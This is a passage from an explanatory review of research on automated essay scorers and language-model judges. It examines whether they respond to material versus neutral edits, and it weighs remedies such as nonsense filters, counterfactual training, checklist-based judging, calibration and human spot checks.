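The bottom row makes the results look worse. Llama changed its score after 25% of the neutral edits but only 5% of the factual errors, and Gemini changed its score after 29% of the neutral edits and 27% of the factual errors. These judges may have been reacting to the amount of new wording, since a paraphrase can alter every sentence while a factual error may alter one word. GPT-4 Turbo, however, responded more often to factual errors (46%) than to neutral edits (29%). The researchers don't report how often the scores changed when nothing had been edited.

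The students decided whether an error deserved a penalty, but not how large the penalty should be. Many teachers would overlook one misspelling in a long answer if the smallest possible deduction were a whole point. An unchanged score is stronger evidence of overstability when the error is in the arithmetic than when it is a misspelling. Reports that judges can give high marks to near-empty answers show undeserved credit, as the BABEL essays did, but not how a judge responds to an edit.

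### Reversing the answer

Bagaria and colleagues tested a judge on larger changes. They sampled 500 medical conversations from HealthBench, each with one criterion, and had Mistral-7B write two responses to each, one to meet the criterion and one to break it. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, then marked each response separately as a pass or a fail. Both models are small by current standards.

The judge gave the expected pair of verdicts for 37.7% of the 493 usable pairs. The remaining 62.3% include two different faults:

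| Response written to meet the criterion | Response written to break it | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Fail | 186 | 37.7% |
| Fail | Pass | 88 | 17.8% |
| Pass | Pass | 107 | 21.7% |
| Fail | Fail | 112 | 22.7% |

Only the last two rows could show overstability. Together they contain 219 pairs, or 44.4%, although the paper's text gives 39.6%. In the second row, the verdict changed in the wrong direction.

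A judge that tossed a coin for every response would put about a quarter of the pairs in each row, and its verdict would stay the same half the time. Qwen's verdict stayed the same slightly less than half the time. It passed 59% of the responses written to meet the criterion and 40% of those written to break it, so it responded only weakly to the difference. This looks more like poor accuracy than a tendency to stick to a verdict.

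Some of the inaccuracy may be random. The paper lists a temperature of 1.0 for all its models, a setting at which a model often gives different outputs for the same input. Bagaria and colleagues didn't submit any response twice to measure this noise.

Some of Mistral-7B's "bad" responses may also have met the criterion, in which case the judge would be correct to pass both responses. The researchers inspected the pairs by hand, but they don't report how many people did so, whether those people agreed or whether any were clinicians. The responses in each pair were also written separately, so they could differ in many ways unrelated to the criterion. The experiment suggests that this judge marks medical answers poorly, but it can't show how the judge would score an answer if only a dose were changed to a wrong one.

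### Reversing the criterion

In a second experiment, Bagaria and colleagues kept the response fixed and had Mistral-7B reverse the criterion. They used 1,000 conversations, with responses from two other models, Gemma and Llama. The verdict changed for 16.8% of the Gemma responses and 32.2% of the Llama responses.

| Verdicts under the two criteria | Gemma responses | Llama responses |
|---|---|---|
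| One pass and one fail | 168 | 322 |
| Fail both times | 824 | 646 |
| Pass both times | 8 | 31 |

The researchers treat every unchanged verdict as an error, but a response can fail both a criterion and its reversal. For example, if the criterion is "gives the correct starting dose" and the reversed version is "gives a wrong starting dose", a response that never mentions a dose fails both, so its verdict should stay the same. If the reversed version were "does not give the correct starting dose", the same response would pass, and the verdict should change. The paper doesn't report how many reversals were of each kind.

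This ambiguity affects nearly all the unchanged verdicts. The judge gave a fail both times in 824 of the 832 unchanged cases for the Gemma responses and in 646 of the 677 for the Llama responses. The headline rates therefore can't show how often the judge ignored the criterion.

Two passes are easier to interpret, because no response can satisfy both a criterion and its opposite. The judge passed only 8 Gemma responses and 31 Llama responses both times, but it passed few responses overall. Of the 1,000 Gemma responses, it passed 133 under one version of the criteria and 51 under the other. If the two verdicts were unrelated, about 7 Gemma responses and about 29 Llama responses would pass both times by chance. The observed counts are close to these, so the small number of double passes is not evidence that the judge understood the reversals.

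A better test would use only responses that clinicians agree meet the original criterion. Each should fail the reversed criterion, so any pass would be an error.

### Predicting verdicts without the answer

Bagaria and colleagues also ran a partial-input test, in which they trained a classifier to predict the judge's verdict from the criterion alone, without the conversation or the response. Its balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on passes and on fails, was between 80% and 88%, depending on which of four models had written the responses. Guessing would give 50%. The classifier also did better than guessing on ResearchRubrics, a collection of research questions outside medicine.

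Balanced accuracy is the right measure because one verdict was much more common than the other. On the main HealthBench set, always guessing the more common verdict would be right about 89% of the time for the Gemma responses. The classifier's ordinary accuracy for that model was 83%, which would make it look useless.

The researchers worry that the wording of a criterion influences the verdict regardless of the response. Criteria that led to fails tended to be longer and to contain words like "fail" and "not" more often. But some criteria are harder to meet. Almost any medical answer might advise the patient to see a doctor, while few give an exact dose. A careful clinician would pass the first criterion more often than the second, so a classifier could also learn to predict the clinician's verdicts from the criteria.

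As with the hypothesis-only classifiers for textual inference, the classifier's success doesn't show that the judge ignored the missing text. To separate the two explanations, researchers could have clinicians mark the same responses and train a second classifier on the clinicians' verdicts. If the judge's verdicts were much more predictable than the clinicians', that would suggest the judge relies too heavily on the wording of the criterion.

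Bagaria and colleagues recognise that differences in difficulty could explain the classifier's success, and they ran the two reversal experiments to rule this out. Those experiments don't settle the question, because they have the problems described above.

### Turning the scale upside down

A rubric usually attaches a description to each number, such as 5 for "excellent" and 1 for "poor". Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, swapped the numbers so that 1 meant "excellent", and left the descriptions unchanged. To compare the two sets of scores, they converted each reversed score $s$ back to the usual scale:

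$$\tilde{s} = 6 - s.$$

A judge that gives an answer a 4 on the usual scale should give it a 2 on the reversed one, which converts back to 4. The researchers also ran the usual rubric twice to measure each judge's noise. Their main measure is

$$\Delta = A_{\text{floor}} - A_{\text{flip}},$$

where $A_{\text{floor}}$ is how often the two ordinary runs agree exactly, and $A_{\text{flip}}$ is how often the first ordinary run agrees with the converted scores.

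Across the 35 combinations of seven judges and five collections tested, $\Delta$ was above zero in 34 and above 2 percentage points in 30. On SummEval, a collection of news summaries, GPT-4o mini repeated its own score 90% of the time but matched it only 65% of the time after the reversal. For GPT-5.4, a newer model, the corresponding rates were 86% and 82%.

Subtracting the noise changes which judges look reliable. On the same collection, Gemma 4 and GPT-5.4 matched their original scores about equally often after the reversal (81% and 82%). But Gemma repeated its scores 98% of the time when nothing had changed, so the reversal affected its scores much more than GPT-5.4's.

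Kim and colleagues describe this as a failure to follow the meaning of the rubric, but $\Delta$ counts two different faults as the same failure. Suppose again that a judge gives an answer a 4 on the usual scale. If it still gives a 4 on the reversed scale, it has ignored the new definitions and is overstable. If it gives a 1 or a 3, it may have noticed the reversal but graded the answer a little differently. This would be oversensitivity, because renumbering the scale shouldn't affect the judge's opinion of the answer. $\Delta$ also doesn't detect a judge that ignores the reversal and gives a 3 both times, since 3 is the middle of the scale and converts to itself.

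Other results in the paper suggest that oversensitivity is the main fault. On MT-Bench, a collection of conversations, the scale ran from 1 to 10 and had no middle number, so a judge that always kept its old number would never match its original score after conversion. GPT-4o mini matched it 50% of the time and GPT-5.4 59% of the time, so both must have followed the reversal in many cases.

The researchers also ranked the systems that had written the SummEval summaries, once with each scale. A judge that ignored the reversal would invert the ranking, giving a rank correlation of −1. The actual correlations were between 0.82 and 0.96. On BiGGen-Bench, which covers many different skills, five of the seven judges produced the same ranking both times. The correlation for GPT-4o mini was much lower, at 0.29.

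Some individual scores may still be overstable. The researchers could find them by counting how often a judge gives the same number, other than 3, on both five-point scales.

### A different explanation for every text, but the same score

Users may trust a score more when it comes with a detailed explanation. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) found a judge whose explanations were specific to each text but whose scores hardly varied. They had language models score research proposals based on machine-learning papers submitted to conferences. When they replaced Mistral Small 3.1 with version 3.2 without changing the instructions, the new version gave 93.3% of 300 proposals the same score.

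Zhang and Yang ruled out a technical fault in the 252 responses they checked. All contained a readable score, and none was cut short. The explanations were about 460 characters long and discussed the proposal in question. On average, two explanations shared fewer than 5% of their three-word sequences, so the model wasn't repeating a stock paragraph.

Some proposals deserved higher scores than others. The researchers had used human reviewers' assessments to choose 12 sound proposals and 12 flawed ones as reference cases. The older Mistral separated the two groups by 0.73 standard deviations and the newer one by only 0.24. Four other open models in the study separated them by 1.00 to 3.92 standard deviations.

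These comparisons are between different proposals, not between a text and its edited version, but the near-constant scores still show overstability. If a judge gives almost every proposal the same score, replacing a sound proposal with a flawed one will rarely change the score. Such a judge would pass most of Dev and colleagues' consistency tests.

The explanations show that the proposal affected what the model wrote, but not that the model's assessment affected the score. Low overlap in wording also doesn't show that the explanations identified the right faults, because two explanations can differ just by naming different topics.

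Zhang and Yang tested whether the model could still recognise flaws by asking it to list each proposal's defects without giving a score. Mistral 3.2 listed an average of 8.75 defects for the flawed proposals and 8.0 for the sound ones, while the older version listed slightly more for the sound proposals than for the flawed ones. They conclude that the new model could still tell the groups apart but went wrong when turning its assessment into a number. This is plausible, but an average difference of 0.75 defects between two groups of 12 could easily be due to chance.

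Rewording the instructions partly repaired the scoring, which is a better reason to suspect the scoring step. At every temperature, the model using the original instructions gave the same score to 88–90% of the 48 reference proposals (the sound and flawed ones plus 24 others). With a paraphrase of the same rubric, this fell to between 50% and 73%, though the scores were still less spread out than those of the older version. The fault also didn't affect every task, since Mistral 3.2 could still distinguish good from bad when it scored code reviews.

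FBI provides a simpler example of explanations that don't match scores. Doddapaneni and colleagues took cases where the score had not changed and had another model look for errors mentioned in the explanations. It found some, but most of the missed errors weren't mentioned, so reading the explanations would have helped only a little.

### Research papers with faulty reasoning

A judge can also write a full review instead of a short explanation. Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, tested systems that write peer reviews. They took 133 papers accepted at major AI and language-technology conferences and had GPT-4o mini damage the reasoning in three ways:

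| Part of the paper | How the edit damaged it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Presented a correlation as a cause, swapped cause and effect, or removed a condition | A method that beats certain rivals now beats "all existing models" |
| Conclusion | Added a claim that no experiment in the paper supports | A 5% gain is followed by an invented gain of 7% |
| Result | Weakened or reversed a result on which a conclusion depends | A consistency score of 0.907 becomes 0.807 |

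The model made matching changes elsewhere in the paper so that the new version would read smoothly. There were 391 damaged versions in all.

For comparison, the researchers made 540 versions with neutral edits. These edits switched sentences between the active and passive voice, changed American spelling to British or the reverse, added small language errors, or rearranged the layout. They changed slightly more text on average than the damaging edits did, so the amount of editing could not explain a stronger reaction to the damaged papers.

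Each system reviewed the original paper and its edited versions. Dycke and Gurevych measured three changes in the reviews:

- the number of comments about the soundness of the research, which should rise when the reasoning is damaged;
- the share of statements that are positive, which should fall;
- the overall score, which should also fall.

They tested 12 systems. Nine were general models instructed to write a review, and some of the instructions included the conference's guidelines for reviewers. The other three were built for reviewing. Reviewer2 and DeepReviewer had extra training on peer reviews, and TreeReviewer divides the work among several copies of a model.

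To summarise the results, the researchers calculated

$$z = \frac{|\bar{d}_{\text{material}} - \bar{d}_{\text{neutral}}|}{\mathrm{SD}(d_{\text{neutral}})}$$

for each measure and averaged the three values. Here $\bar{d}$ is the average change in the review, and the denominator is how much the changes varied after neutral edits.

| System | General instructions | With reviewing guidelines |
|---|---|---|
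| GPT-4.1 | 0.078 | Not reported |
| Phi-4 | 0.072 | 0.029 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.063 | 0.053 |
| DeepSeek 14B | 0.063 | 0.051 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.018 | 0.044 |

Reviewer2 had the largest value, 0.126, while DeepReviewer had 0.042 and TreeReviewer 0.040. After correcting for the number of tests, the researchers found no significant difference between damaged and neutral papers for any system on any measure.

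#### What "no significant effect" means here

Dycke and Gurevych conclude that the systems fail to detect faulty reasoning. A non-significant result can't establish this by itself, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. The group sizes allow a rough estimate. If every edited paper counts as an independent observation and both groups vary equally, the 95% margin of error for one measure is

$$1.96\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{391} + \tfrac{1}{540}} \approx 0.13$$

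standard deviations. The true margin could differ, because the versions of one paper are all compared with the same original review.

With a margin of only 0.13, a large average effect is unlikely. For a system with a measured effect of 0.06, the plausible values would extend to about 0.19, and even for Reviewer2 they would extend only to about 0.26.

The measured effects are also close to what chance would produce. Since $z$ ignores the direction of each difference, it is above zero even when the damage has no effect. Under the same assumptions, chance alone would give an average of about 0.05, and the average across the 12 systems is 0.057.

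The data are still consistent with systems that detect a few flaws. Suppose a system deducts one point whenever it detects a flaw, but detects only one in ten. Its average score falls by 0.1 points. If its scores also vary with a standard deviation of one point after neutral edits, this drop is 0.1 standard deviations, and an experiment of this size would miss it about two times in three.

Dycke and Gurevych simulated a good reviewer to check that their method could detect one. The simulated reviewer paraphrased an existing review and, for each damaged paper, added a comment on the planted flaw and lowered the score. Its $z$ was 1.70, which shows that the measures can detect a reviewer that reports every flaw. But its $z$ was high partly because its reviews barely changed after neutral edits, which made the denominator small. A real system that made the same comments would have a lower $z$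 if the rest of its review varied more.

Counting how many reviews mention the planted flaw would be a more sensitive test. The researchers chose not to do this because a reviewer has limited space and may have more serious complaints. They mention an earlier study in which GPT-4o mini found about 40% of errors in papers, and suggest that many of those errors could be spotted with background knowledge alone. The two studies also measured different things, which may help explain why their results differ.

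#### How much should the reviews have changed?

Three researchers with postgraduate training checked 92 of the damaged versions and judged that about 90% of the edits harmed the paper's soundness. However, they often disagreed about whether an edit did harm, with an agreement score of 0.20 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They disagreed most often about edited conclusions and findings, where adding a word such as "significant" could be either a false statistical claim or ordinary emphasis.

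Human reviewers did not review the damaged papers. They might reject a paper that reverses cause and effect but overlook a consistency score of 0.807, especially if the rest of the paper is strong. The study therefore shows that the edits hardly affected the systems' reviews on average, but not how far those reviews fell short of human ones. Some systems also received papers shortened to fit input limits, which may have removed some of the edits.

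The reviews varied a lot, even though their average hardly changed. Reviews of an original paper and its neutrally edited version shared 57% of their combined claims for GPT-4o mini with general instructions, and 27% for DeepReviewer. These systems are therefore closer to the hypothetical grader B, whose scores changed in ways that didn't match the damage, than to a grader that always returns the same score. No system reviewed an unchanged paper twice, so it is unclear how much of this variation came from the neutral edits rather than noise.

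### Newer judges that do respond

In Zhang and Yang's study, two recent OpenAI models clearly distinguished sound proposals from flawed ones when given the same instructions that produced Mistral's near-constant scores. GPT-5.4 separated the two groups by 3.52 standard deviations, and GPT-5.5, though stricter overall, separated them by 3.11. Two DeepSeek models separated them by 1.78 and 2.12.

The models may have used information from outside the text. Some of the proposals came from papers that a model could have seen in training, and Qwen 3.6, another judge in the study, correctly named the source of 29% of them. A judge that recognises a well-regarded paper can give the proposal a high score without detecting its strengths. Sound and flawed proposals may also differ in other ways, such as how clearly they are written. Comparing a proposal with a copy in which one claim has been changed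 would avoid both problems.

In another experiment, Zhang and Yang gave judges sound proposals, each with a list of defects from a different proposal attached. Qwen 3.5 lowered its scores by an average of 0.95 points and Qwen 3.6 by 0.30. A judge that checked the list against the proposal should have ignored the list.

*C2-Faith* (2026) reports that three judges, including OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, caught many of the errors planted in step-by-step reasoning. DeepSeek had the highest detection rate, but it also reported errors in 29.6% of the unaltered reasoning. Accounting for such false alarms, o4-mini was the best at telling altered reasoning from unaltered reasoning.

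DeepSeek could evidently notice wrong steps, but it did much worse when the researchers deleted steps and asked whether the reasoning was complete. When few steps were missing, its scores barely correlated with how much was missing. This suggests overstability, at least if the missing steps were necessary and a reader couldn't easily fill them in.

A judge can detect fallacies reliably and still be influenced by tone. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), four fast "decision models", which choose an answer without writing an explanation, detected inserted fallacies 95–98% of the time. But when the researchers rewrote the better answer in a different emotional tone without changing its content, the models kept their verdict in only 11–60% of cases. The judges that write explanations had the same weakness.

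It isn't always clear whether a strong response to a change is a fault. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) examines judges that score decisions about whether two database entries describe the same thing. Reversing the decision shown to the judge moved its score by more than 2 points in 53–99% of pairs, and stronger judges reacted more. If the original decision was right, the reversed one is wrong and should score much lower. But the score would also move if the judge relied on whichever label it was shown. The paper leaves both explanations open for the stronger judges. A tester could separate them by checking whether the correct label scores higher even when the judge is shown the wrong one first.

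## What makes a scorer respond to content, and what does it cost?

A developer whose scorer ignores content can screen texts before scoring them, train the scorer on edited texts, change the judge's task, or have people review some texts. These remedies work best against gibberish. There is much less evidence that they catch a single false claim in a fluent answer, such as "The dam ruined the farmers".

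### Filtering out nonsense before scoring

Cahill and colleagues built a filter to catch BABEL essays that uses the measurements e-rater already makes. A random forest (a set of decision trees that vote) learned from these measurements to tell BABEL essays from student essays. The student essays answered the same questions and had similar e-rater scores, so the forest couldn't succeed just by separating high scores from low ones. It trained on 165,070 essays and classified all of the remaining 41,260 correctly.

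The measurements that earn BABEL's nonsense essays high scores could also expose them. Extremely rare words can keep adding to a score in e-rater's weighted sum, but a decision tree used as a filter can treat the same extreme value as a sign of a BABEL essay. On all five exam tasks, BABEL and student essays barely overlapped on the vocabulary measure. They overlapped considerably on four of the five on the coherence measure, which sounds more relevant to nonsense. The filter therefore seems to detect BABEL's strange vocabulary more than its lack of meaning, so a program that wrote nonsense in ordinary words might get past it.

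False alarms were rare. Cahill and colleagues ran the filter on 434,656 real exam essays, and it flagged 90 of them, or about one in 4,800, according to their breakdown by task. (Their summary gives 76, the figure for one task.) Human raters had already given 58 of the flagged essays a zero or declared them unscorable, while 31 had received a score of 1 and one a score of 2. Sending such essays to a person takes little work and is unlikely to harm a good student. But the researchers call BABEL an extreme case and expect essays that mix some nonsense with reasonable text to be harder to identify.

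They also tried a more general measure of whether an essay's words belong together. Each word has a vector, a list of numbers learned from a large collection of news, and words that people use in similar contexts have similar vectors. For an essay with $n$ content words, the measure is the average similarity over all pairs:

$$C = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(v_i, v_j).$$

BABEL essays averaged between 0.092 and 0.096, and student essays between 0.103 and 0.135. The two groups overlapped little on four tasks but a good deal on the fifth, where candidates compare two sources. This measure can't detect a reversed claim. In an essay with 200 content words, replacing "helped" with "ruined" affects only 1% of the pairs, and "ruined" goes with "floods" and "farmers" about as naturally as "helped" does.

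Singla and colleagues built a filter that doesn't need examples of nonsense:

1. Train GPT-2 on ordinary essays, so that it learns to predict their wording.
2. Calculate each essay's perplexity, which is high when the model finds the words surprising.
3. Give the perplexities of ordinary essays to an isolation forest. This method splits the values at random points until each essay is alone. An essay with an unusual value ends up alone after only a few splits.
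4. Flag any new essay that the forest isolates unusually quickly.

For an essay of $n$ tokens, perplexity is usually calculated as

$$P(x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})\Big),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives each token after reading the ones before it. The researchers set the forest to treat 1% of the training essays as anomalies. They report results for three ASAP questions:

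| Essays | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.4–0.9% |
| Sentences or words shuffled | 98–100% |
| Words replaced with similar ones | 80–83% |
| BABEL | 100% |

The edits in the third row replaced about a fifth of the words, and the filter still missed between 17% and 20% of the essays. A single false word is much harder to catch. Suppose an essay of 300 tokens has a perplexity of 30, and "ruined" is a tenth as likely as "helped" in its sentence. If the other words stay equally likely, replacing "helped" with "ruined" multiplies the perplexity by $10^{1/300}$, which raises it to about 30.2. Perplexity varies far more than that between ordinary essays.

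A larger language model wouldn't remove the problem, because perplexity measures how expected the wording is, and a fluent false statement can be more expected than an awkwardly worded true one. Singla and colleagues had found that their graders failed to mark down false statements, but they didn't test the filter on such statements. Any essay that passes the filter still goes to the same grader.

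They also ran a small pilot in which three language-testing experts and 20 candidates tried to fool a testing company's grader. The detectors caught an average of 92% of the attempts that used repetition, invented words, gibberish or inserted trigger words, but only 52% of those that used bad grammar or repeated part of the question. These last two tactics are hard to flag because weak writers make grammatical mistakes without trying to cheat, and many good answers begin by restating the question.

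### Training on edited texts

A more direct approach is to include damaged essays in the training data, with lower scores. Kabra and colleagues tried this with the five types of edit on which people and automatic graders had disagreed most. Half of the training essays were edited. The target score for each of these was the original essay's score minus the average deduction people had made for that type of edit, such as 2 points for grammatical errors.

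Kabra and colleagues describe the gains as marginal. When they tested a grader on the type of edit it had trained on, undeserved rises in score became smaller and falls became larger, as they should. But the share of edited essays whose scores rose also went up. The researchers seem to count this increase as an improvement, although it is a deterioration by their own definition. They also tested graders on types of edit absent from training, but they plot those results without giving figures.

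The target scores may be partly responsible for the problem. Every essay with the same type of edit loses the same number of points, however badly the edit damages it. A grader can therefore match the targets by recognising signs of the edit, without learning how much it harms the essay.

Counterfactual training uses smaller and more careful edits. People change a text just enough to change its correct label, and the model trains on both versions. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, did this with film reviews and textual inference. Classifiers trained on only the original or only the edited texts did badly on the other set. Training on both sets largely solved this.

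The linear scorer from the discussion of training shows why this can work. In its training essays, length had a correlation of 0.9 with the quality of the content. Suppose a developer adds one edited copy of each essay, with the same length but with content whose quality is unrelated to length, and people grade the copies. In the combined data, the correlation falls to 0.45. The formula for the best weights then gives these results:

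| | Ordinary essays only | With edited copies |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on measured content | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| Weight on length | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| Fall in score when content falls by 2 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| Correlation with human scores on ordinary essays | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Change in score when a neutral edit shifts the content measure by 1 | 0.16 | 0.44 |

The scorer now responds almost three times as strongly to a loss of content, but its scores match human scores less closely on ordinary essays because it relies less on a cue that is useful for scoring them. It also overreacts more to neutral edits that distort its measure of content, such as misspellings that make a correct claim harder to recognise. A more accurate measure of content would reduce both problems.

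The benefit depends on the edits breaking the link between length and quality. If editors damage the content by deleting sentences, the edited essays will be shorter as well as worse, and the scorer can still rely on length.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) extends this kind of training to reward models, using both material and neutral edits. A language model identifies the qualities that a good answer to the prompt should have, then rewrites answers to improve or worsen one of them, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version. Other pairs differ mainly in ways that shouldn't matter, and the training labels them as ties. The ties should discourage the reward model from reacting to neutral edits, provided that the language model has labelled the edits correctly. The trained reward models were more accurate on RewardBench, a public collection of answer pairs,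 but that accuracy doesn't separately measure how often they respond to material edits and to neutral ones.

A model that improves on one type of edit may not improve on others, as Jia and Liang found when they moved their distracting sentences. A developer should therefore keep whole types of edit out of the training data and test on those. A random split would hide this failure because the same types of edit would appear in both the training and test data.

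### Changing what the judge has to do

A language-model judge can sometimes become more responsive without retraining. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, describe a system called RULERS that makes the judge work through a checklist and point to evidence. It has three stages:

1. A language model turns the rubric into a checklist, which then stays the same for every text.
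2. The judge marks each item as absent (0), partly present (1) or clearly present (2) and cites evidence from the text. A program checks the citations against the text.
3. A formula fitted to 200 texts with human scores converts the results to the human scale.

Hong and colleagues tested four models as judges on four collections of texts. RULERS agreed with human scores better than four other methods in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and collection. Since those methods didn't use human-scored examples, the researchers also gave them the same kind of calibration, using GPT-4o mini as the judge. The table shows the QWK for the judge's score alone, for that score after calibration, and for RULERS.

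| Collection | Direct score | Calibrated direct score | RULERS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0, essays based on sources | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| DREsS, essays by learners of English | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| SummHF, summaries | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| WebNLG, descriptions of data | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

Calibration explains only part of the improvement. The comparison still favours RULERS, because its formula receives several scores and indicators for each text, while the formula for direct scoring receives one number. The contribution of the evidence is also uncertain. Without it, QWK on ASAP 2.0 fell from 0.71 to 0.68, with a standard error of about 0.04. QWK also fell slightly on the other three collections.

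These agreement figures do not test for overstability. Neither do Hong and colleagues' sensitivity tests, which reorder and paraphrase the rubric without changing its meaning.

The citation check can also miss claims that contradict the passage. If a checklist item is "makes a claim and supports it with a reason", a judge can quote "The dam ruined the farmers because it held back the spring floods" and mark the item as clearly present. The quotation is genuine, so it passes the check. Catching the error requires an item such as "the claim agrees with the passage", and the judge has to compare the claim with the passage.

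Even when a judge catches the error, the score may not change. RULERS averages the marks for all the items under one quality, such as content, and rounds the result to a whole number on the scale. On a scale from 1 to 6, an answer with full marks on every item gets a 6. If one of four items drops from 2 to 0, the average falls to three-quarters of the maximum, which converts to 4.75 and rounds to 5. With twelve items, the same error gives 5.58, which rounds to 6. A long checklist can therefore leave the score unchanged unless important items carry more weight.

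#### Giving the judge the official answer

For questions with a definite answer, giving the judge that answer may matter more than giving it detailed criteria. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* tested this on 12 questions from Taiwanese national exams. Six judges (two language models, each at three levels of reasoning effort) graded the same responses with the full scoring guide, with the official answer alone, and with neither.

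The study measured reliability as the share of variation in scores that reflects differences between answers rather than between judges. Reliability was 0.880 with the full guide and 0.888 with the official answer alone, but 0.628 with neither. Without the official answer, the judges also scored higher by an average of 7.4% of full marks.

Another result comes closer to measuring responsiveness. On the five questions where answers had clearly differed in score, the study compared how far apart the judges placed those answers under each condition. With only the official answer, the median spread was 114% of its original size, and with neither it was 68%. The judges could still separate the answers to a mathematics question and a civics question, apparently because they could solve those questions themselves. On questions that required the official answer, the spread shrank to between 30% and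 36%.

These results make sense because a judge can't penalise a wrong answer if it has no right answer to compare it with. But they come from only a few questions, and no human marker scored the answers, so the judges could agree with one another and still be wrong. The remedy is also hard to extend to essays, because the exam boards publish no official answer for them. Even with detailed criteria, the judges gave the six models' essays nearly the same scores. The essays may have been equally good, or the judges may have been unable to tell them apart.

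#### Scoring each quality separately

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) audited 12 language-model judges and tested another change of design. The data included 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, each with scores for five qualities and a total out of 1,000. When a judge scores all five qualities at once, a general impression can influence every score. Sunkavalli measured this "halo" as the correlation that remains between the five scores after accounting for the essay's quality and the judge's severity.

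In a test of six inexpensive judges, asking for each score in a separate call cut the median halo from 0.31 to 0.16. Separate calls might therefore help each score reflect damage to the quality it measures, but the experiment didn't test this because it didn't edit any essays. Making five calls also costs more than making one.

### Why averaging doesn't help

Developers often ask a judge for several scores and average them. Averaging makes the result steadier, but if the judge gives both the original and the reversed dam answer a 3 every time, both averages will be 3.

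The audit shows how little averaging can change. Sunkavalli had fixed the main hypotheses and analyses before collecting the scores, and each judge scored every essay three times. He then divided the variation in the ENEM totals by source:

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Differences between essays | 56.7% |
| Differences between exam questions | 3.5% |
| Some judges being more severe than others | 16.7% |
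| Judges being more severe on some questions | 1.0% |
| Judges differing about particular essays | 14.3% |
| The same judge giving the same essay different scores | 7.8% |

Averaging repeated scores from one judge reduces only the last row. A single score typically differs from the average judge's score by 98 points (the standard deviation). Averaging three scores lowers this to 92 points, and averaging infinitely many would lower it only to 88. These figures leave out any error in the average judge's score, and 11 of the 12 judges scored lower than people did.

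Nine judges met the audit's consistency standard on one attempt, and the other three needed two. Accuracy was harder to achieve. Sunkavalli compared averages of three scores with human scores on four ASAP questions, each with two human raters. On three of the four questions, even the best judge for that question had a larger typical error than a second human rater.

Averaging different judges' scores can cancel some errors particular to one judge, but not errors they all share. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* found the same reliability, about 0.92, with two judges as with six and concluded that one judge is enough. But its formula estimates the reliability of a single judge's score, so adding judges wouldn't be expected to raise the figure.

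Calibration can help when a judge is too severe. Sunkavalli estimated each judge's average error from 100 human-scored essays and subtracted it from its other scores. The typical error on new essays fell from 191 points to 160. But adding the same number $b$ to every score leaves the response to an edit unchanged:

$$\big(f(x') + b\big) - \big(f(x) + b\big) = f(x') - f(x).$$

Multiplying a grader's scores by a constant enlarges its response. Grader C's scores fell by 0.2 points where the raters took off 2. Multiplying its scores by ten would produce the right average fall, but it would also raise its noise floor from 0.05 to 0.5 and magnify its response to neutral edits tenfold. Averaging can then reduce the noise, but it can't remove a consistent response to a neutral edit.

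### Deciding which texts people should read

If a scorer is meant to save people time, they can't check every text. Filters are one way to choose which texts to check, but their value depends on how many ordinary texts they flag. Out of 10,000 ordinary essays, the perplexity filter would flag between 40 and 90, few enough for a few people to read.

Singla and colleagues' other detector would create much more work. It looks for short strings, such as "loyalty gratitude friendship", that sharply change a grader's scores. On one question, it flagged 99% of the essays that contained a string, and 84% of the essays it flagged did contain one. Because half of the test essays contained a string, these figures imply that it also flagged about 19% of the ordinary essays. If only one essay in 100 contained a string, a batch of 10,000 would produce 99 correct flags and about 1,870 false ones.

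Errors near a pass mark also matter, because even a small one can change the result. Sunkavalli examined a pass mark of 600 on the ENEM essays, using the most severe of the inexpensive judges. Before calibration, 56% of all essays passed on the human scores but failed on the judge's. After calibration this fell to 10%, but another 16% passed on the judge's scores despite failing on the human ones. He concludes that none of the judges should make pass-or-fail decisions without human help.

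Neither method is likely to find a fluent answer that makes a false claim and has a comfortably high score. The scorer's confidence is also a poor guide, as Gupta and colleagues found with damaged inputs. Disagreement between two judges can reveal an error that only one makes, but if both ignore the claim, they will agree.

A random sample is therefore necessary, even if it seems inefficient. If an overstable scorer has given undeserved marks to 1% of texts, people need to read about 300 random ones to have a 95% chance of finding at least one case. They should score the texts without seeing the machine's score. When they find a case, they can write material edits of the same kind and test how often the scorer misses them.

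The checks have to continue after a model changes. In the audit, replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with version 4.6 lowered the average ENEM score by 133 points. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions would have had at least an 86% chance of detecting four of the five version changes that Sunkavalli studied. But a change in average severity doesn't show whether a scorer is overstable, so the set should also include original essays paired with materially edited versions.

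### Choosing between two graders

Making a scorer respond more to material edits can make it respond more to neutral ones too. Experiments by Chen, Ji and Evans showed that this doesn't always happen, so a developer has to measure both responses.

Suppose a developer tests two graders on 200 material edits and 200 neutral ones, all confirmed by raters. Suppose also that whenever a material edit changes a score, the score moves in the right direction.

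| | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| Material edits that it misses | 40% | 15% |
| Neutral edits that change its score | 4% | 20% |
| Average share of correct reactions | 78% | 82.5% |

Grader B would do better than grader A on a test with only material edits, and worse on a test with only neutral edits. B also does better on the average in the last row, but that average treats the two kinds of case as equally common and the two failures as equally bad.

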